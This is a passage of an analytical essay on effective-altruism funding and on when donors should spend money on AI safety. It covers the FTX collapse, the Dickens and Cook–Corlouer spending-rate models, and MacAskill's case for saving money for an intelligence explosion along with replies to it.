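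About $31 billion of the $36 billion increase came from the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the founders of FTX, chiefly Sam Bankman-Fried. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of the money for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and FTX did not exist in 2015. Persuading a rich person to give to longtermist causes is a return on movement building, but if that person's Facebook shares then triple in price, the gain is a return on the shares. Much of the growth that seemed to show the strength of non-financial investment was therefore financial, and came from a few risky assets.

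Other measures are closer to what community building is meant to produce. 80,000 Hours estimated that the number of committed members grew 10–20% a year from 2018 to 2020, and that yearly giving grew about 21% a year, from $160 million in 2015 to $420 million. Both rates are higher than the long-run return on shares. But *Why hasn't effective altruism grown since 2015?*, an essay from March 2021, noted that grants rose fast and then stagnated for several years, and that Google searches peaked in 2017 and fell back to around their 2015 level. Todd attributed this to Open Philanthropy deliberately holding its grants steady while it built up staff, and to the movement shifting from reaching new people to helping interested ones into useful jobs.

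FTX collapsed in November 2022. Sempere (2022) estimated in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* that the money nominally available to effective altruism had peaked at close to $50 billion, including Bankman-Fried's $24 billion fortune. That fortune almost entirely disappeared, as Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported, and the FTX Future Fund's team resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many promised grants. The FTX Foundation had given out $160 million by that September, and Sempere guessed that 50–80% of it went to longtermist causes. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) criticised leaders for announcing $46 billion in commitments when some commitments never materialise. Todd's article had warned that FTX could lose 80% of its value,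 but counted the founders' wealth at full value.

Without the $16.5 billion Todd had attributed to FTX, his total comes to about $30 billion, or growth of 17% a year since 2015. Technology shares had also fallen by then. A rough estimate from that month put the total loss at about 55%, which would leave about $21 billion and growth of 11% a year. That is still above the 7% Trammell had cited for US shares, but the portfolio was far riskier, and part of the growth came from new donors.

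Donors' giving changed less than their wealth. A reader of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* calculated that longtermist grants fell by 13% from 2022 to 2024. The post first described a steady decline across all causes, then withdrew the claim after readers supplied missing data. Funding for AI safety has since grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts another $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to the field in 2025.

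Some of this may be a return on early longtermist giving, if that giving recruited or persuaded people who now control the money. But larger grants from an existing fortune are not new resources, and rapid progress in AI would have alarmed some funders anyway. We can't credit the early gifts without knowing how much of the money would have arrived without them. This is Trammell's worry about recruits, applied on a much larger scale.

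## When to spend money on AI risk

Anyone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, to arrive soon seems to have an obvious reason to spend money on AI safety quickly. Two models from 2021 and 2022 partly support this, since in both the rate of spending is higher when AGI is closer. But the rates differ widely between the models, and in 2026 MacAskill argued for saving most of the money even though he thinks the decisive period is close.

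### Two models of the spending rate

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) models a single fund that holds all the money for AI safety. Once a decade, the fund decides how much to spend on research and invests the rest. The date AGI arrives and the amount of research needed to make it safe are both unknown. If the fund has not paid for enough research when AGI arrives, everyone dies. If it has, humanity survives and the fund gets value equal to the logarithm of its remaining money.

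Surveys at the time gave even odds of AGI by about 2050. On that assumption, the fund should invest everything while AGI is very unlikely and later spend up to 3% of its capital a year. If there are even odds of AGI within a decade, it should spend 5% a year for the first ten years. If even odds are a century away, it should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, arrived at much higher rates. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year on AI risk. These are the average yearly rates they recommended for 2022 to 2030:

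| Even odds of AGI by | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

One reason for the gap is that the two models value money after AGI differently. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the fund's only goal is for AGI to go well, so leftover money is worthless. In Dickens's model, a slightly higher risk of extinction is acceptable if it leaves enough extra money afterwards. A reader, William Kiely, objected that leftover money is trivial next to the survival of humanity. In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, which left out the value of leftover money, the fund spent far more each decade, sometimes everything at once. Dickens had no firm view about the world after AGI, but thought the link between AGI dates and spending was more convincing if it held even when the money had other uses.

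The models also differ in what money buys. Cook and Corlouer's fund builds up a stock of research and a stock of influence over how AGI is developed. With their main estimates, research follows this equation:

yearly change in research = x^0.3 − 0.03R

Here x is the year's spending on research and R is the existing stock, about 3% of which goes out of date each year. The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's spending buys only 23% more research, so the same money buys more if it is spread over many years. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in 2.8 years, but competition makes it more expensive over time, which is another reason not to leave all the spending to the end.

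Research and influence together make up preparedness, S, which determines the chance of success:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This curve is S-shaped, so extra preparedness helps most near S₀, where the odds are even, and l sets the steepness there. A fund that can reach the steep part before AGI arrives should spend heavily to do so. A poorer fund may do better to save until it can afford to reach it. This probably explains why a harder problem lowers the rate in the 2040 and 2050 rows, where the fund has time to save, but not in the 2030 row.

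The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook had spent "at least five minutes" thinking about each, and sometimes no more than that. When Cook later let nearly all of them vary at random, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year. The best plan with one change of rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The original inputs also included $17 billion of Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth, weeks before FTX collapsed.

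Expected dates have changed a lot since then. In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040. In January 2026, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, compared short (2027), medium (2035) and long (2045) timelines for the full automation of AI research. The main case in Dickens's model is now later than their long timeline.

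Cotton-Barratt's critics can fairly say that dates matter in both models, and matter a lot in Cook and Corlouer's. But much of the spending in these models is what he would call investment. Cook and Corlouer's stock of research, for example, includes trained researchers. Their second model separates things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, from work that is useful only for a short time. In that model, the fund should use up no more than about 3% of its capacity a year on short-lived work if the median date is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030.

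Dickens also tried a version in which labour is the scarce resource. If recruiting and training return 20% a year and the median date is 2050, everyone should recruit and train until then instead of doing direct research or buying shares. Both models describe a fund that controls all the money, so neither shows what a small donor should do with the next $10,000.

### MacAskill's case for waiting

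In 2020 MacAskill doubted that the present was the hinge of history. By 2025 he was urging people to prepare for a century's worth of change within a decade, probably starting in three to seven years. He now expects an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. In the July 2026 podcast with Davidson, he argued that donors should spend most philanthropic money during the explosion, not before it.

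One reason is that investments might return 10 to 100 times the stake, which he thinks the market has not priced in. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has a calculation with similar results. If AI companies go from 4% of the world's wealth to 60%, after allowing for newly issued shares, the average AI investment grows 15-fold relative to everything else. A commenter objected that some of the 60% may belong to new companies that outsiders can't invest in until they have grown a lot.

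MacAskill also expects money to buy more during the explosion. An organisation that doubles its budget today still has to find and train people. Once AI can do that work, a donor could pay for as much as needed and direct it to biodefence, information security or neglected subjects such as population ethics. According to Forethought's summary, donors who adapt faster than large institutions might find "crazy philanthropic bargains".

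Cook and Corlouer's research equation shows how much depends on this second reason. Suppose a fund has $1 billion and four years. If it spends $250 million a year, it gets about 21 units of research, ignoring research that goes out of date. If it waits, grows tenfold and spends the $10 billion in a single year, it gets about 16. Hundredfold growth would raise that to 32. With tenfold growth, waiting produces more research only if the equation's exponent is above about 0.38, and Cook and Corlouer's 90% interval for it ran from 0.1 to 0.6.

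AI workers that anyone can hire instantly would push the exponent towards 1. But Cook and Corlouer set it at 0.05 for the last months before AGI, because they expected that only a few people, perhaps inside the leading company, would have the access needed for useful research. They noted that users who expect a slower takeoff with very capable AI tools could set it much higher.

MacAskill has a related worry that his argument might fail because philanthropists may have to learn how to spend huge sums through one real-world trial after another, which no amount of AI labour can speed up. He also discussed the danger that donors' values drift while they wait. One remedy would be to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a constitution.

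### Tenfold returns in a crowded field

MacAskill's draft on the subject suggests that a large donor might give about 5% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), a reply written for the funding platform Manifund, Carol N proposed 30–50%. Spread evenly over three and a half years, MacAskill's figure is about 1.4% of the current budget a year, and Carol N's is roughly 9–14%.

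The reply's first argument is that future donors already hold AI shares too. Suppose a donor can give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that new donors are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. The donor's $10 billion will then be about 1% of the total. If impact is proportional to the donor's share of funding, giving now does 50 times as much good as waiting.

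The example is worth testing with other figures:

| | Others give now | Others give later | Donor's share now | Donor's share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol N's example | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 50% | 1% |
| Others' giving grows tenfold, with no new donors | $1 billion | $10 billion | 50% | 50% |
| AI safety only | $1.6 billion | $100 billion | 38% | 9% |

In the second row, the equal returns cancel out and the donor has no reason to hurry. The whole fall in the first row comes from new donors. Manifund made much the same point in reply to a reader, saying the gains from AI shares would be great but total giving would grow far more.

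But Carol N's $100 billion a year is probably too high. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, put the philanthropic assets connected with OpenAI and Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion. He thought donors might spend around 10% of that a year, or $40 billion, across all causes. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that even during earlier waves of new wealth, rich people gave away only 1–1.5% a year. The third row uses the LessWrong post's estimates for AI safety: $1.6 billion of giving in 2026 and over $100 billion available in total. It assumes donors spend a tenth of the $100 billion each year and their wealth grows tenfold before they spend it.

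Measuring impact by the donor's share also implies, oddly, that $1 trillion a year does no more good in total than $2 billion. If total good instead grows with the square root of total funding, giving now is still 2.6 times as good as waiting in Carol N's example, but waiting is 1.4 times as good as giving now in the AI safety row. The reply is right that new money weakens the case for waiting, but whether waiting is still better depends on how fast returns diminish.

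This reverses Trammell's argument about impatient funders. Here most of the other money arrives late, so the earlier years are neglected. If the new donors also follow MacAskill's advice, those years will be even more neglected.

### Whether there will be time to spend it

Carol N also argues that some things can't be done quickly, even with more money. A new organisation needs time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors need practice and results to learn from. Spending on the 2026 US elections, which Carol N put at $20 billion, could not be postponed either, and it might affect who governs during an intelligence explosion. A commenter, Denkenberger, added that pilot factories and research on growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions also take a long time.

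MacAskill accepts part of this. He thinks donors should take the good opportunities that exist today, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth a year. Carol N quotes him dividing philanthropy into three kinds: what a donor would have funded anyway, investing to give more later, and spending now in ways that let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He said the last "will often actually look the best".

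This is the investment-like giving Cotton-Barratt defended in 2020, though the person recommending it here wants to save most of the money. Carol N agreed with the point but thought ordinary grants already achieve much of this, because they create organisations that can later use larger sums. So part of the gap between 5% and 30–50% comes from disagreement about how many current grants are good investments. Both sides think the critical period is near, so its timing doesn't settle that question.

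Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, called MacAskill's position "so bonkers" that it was hard to see how he had arrived at it (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #181*). Mowshowitz argued that by the time the saved money is available, either people will be dead or will have lost control, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. He added that buying AI shares might speed up the technology that donors are worried about. Carol N thought MacAskill's suggestion that an aligned AI could run a donor's foundation sounded a lot like letting AI take over.

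Mowshowitz's list leaves out the case where an intelligence explosion is under way but its outcome is still undecided. MacAskill's plan needs such a period, in which AI can replace human researchers, people still control it, and there is enough time to spend the money. In the Forethought note, he and Taylor were doubtful about this if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. They expected the AI safety community to be rich by then but unable to use most of its resources effectively, with little time to employ AI workers before superintelligence. They also thought shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable in the same scenario. Those shares may therefore bring the highest returns when the money is hardest to use.

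When Denkenberger quoted Mowshowitz's objection, Carol N attributed the disagreement to MacAskill's goal. He thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in quality, and that aiming for the best of them is worth far more than preventing extinction. The rough estimates in his note with Taylor fit this explanation. MacAskill's figures imply only a 4–7% chance of a near-best future even if AI never takes over, while Taylor's imply 14–27%. On MacAskill's view, raising that chance from 7% to 14% is worth as much as doubling the probability of avoiding takeover, which is impossible if that probability is already above one half. A donor with this goal loses less by waiting, and may see more clearly during the explosion how to influence what comes after it.

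The note is also relevant to which dates a donor should plan for. Taylor and MacAskill compared the "leverage" of different dates, meaning how much good a given strategy would do if AI research became fully automated then, leaving aside how likely each date is. For preventing AI takeover, they thought experienced researchers who can start immediately should focus on shorter timelines, because people will be scarcer than money. They thought funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, which leave more time to build organisations and perhaps to employ AI workers. For improving futures without a takeover, they tentatively favoured even later dates, such as 2045.

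They estimated that a future without AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case is therefore worth about as much as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. They warned that the order could easily have been different if they had made the estimates on another day. A funder who plans for 2035 still has to choose between buying shares and paying for a training programme that takes eight years to produce results. Cotton-Barratt, who commented on a draft, had made the same point about patient donors.

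### Giving before Anthropic's staff do

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman had already argued for giving sooner because many employees of the AI company Anthropic were sympathetic to effective altruism and might soon be rich (Kaufman 2025, *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*). Suppose others will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000 to give. Giving it all this year, instead of half each year, raises this year's budget by 9% and lowers next year's by only 1%. If the value of funding rises with its logarithm, the $100,000 held back would have to grow about ninefold in a year to do as much good as it would now.

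Kaufman thought this could go wrong if Anthropic failed, if its shares took years to reach the market, or if its staff wanted to fund other things. The second risk has largely gone, because Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The median date in the prediction market Kaufman had cited was June 2027. The first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, compared with $300 billion in Kaufman's post. All the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

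Shareholders may still have to wait before they can sell. The LessWrong post, written before the listing, said they could very likely sell by June 2027. Its author also guessed that about 7% of the company's value would eventually go to good work on AI safety. At the first-day valuation, that would be about $120 billion. A donor who accepts Kaufman's argument may therefore have only months before the new money starts to arrive.

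Kaufman's third worry still applies, and it means the right time to give depends on the cause. One commenter on the LessWrong post expected most Anthropic donors to fund inoffensive safety research that AI companies were already doing, rather than attempts to pause AI development. If so, little of the new money will compete with donations towards a pause, so a donor who favours one has less reason to rush than a donor who funds technical safety research.

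The LessWrong author agrees with MacAskill about saving most of the money but thinks the community is spending too little now. Funding AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence would cost only about $7 billion in today's money, out of more than $100 billion. The author would probably spend most of the total on computing power for AI workers during the explosion. By the author's very rough estimates, giving nonprofits another $1 billion today does as much good as lowering the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. Saving that money to buy AI labour would be equivalent to a reduction of 0.04 to 0.1 points. According to Forethought, MacAskill's case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.
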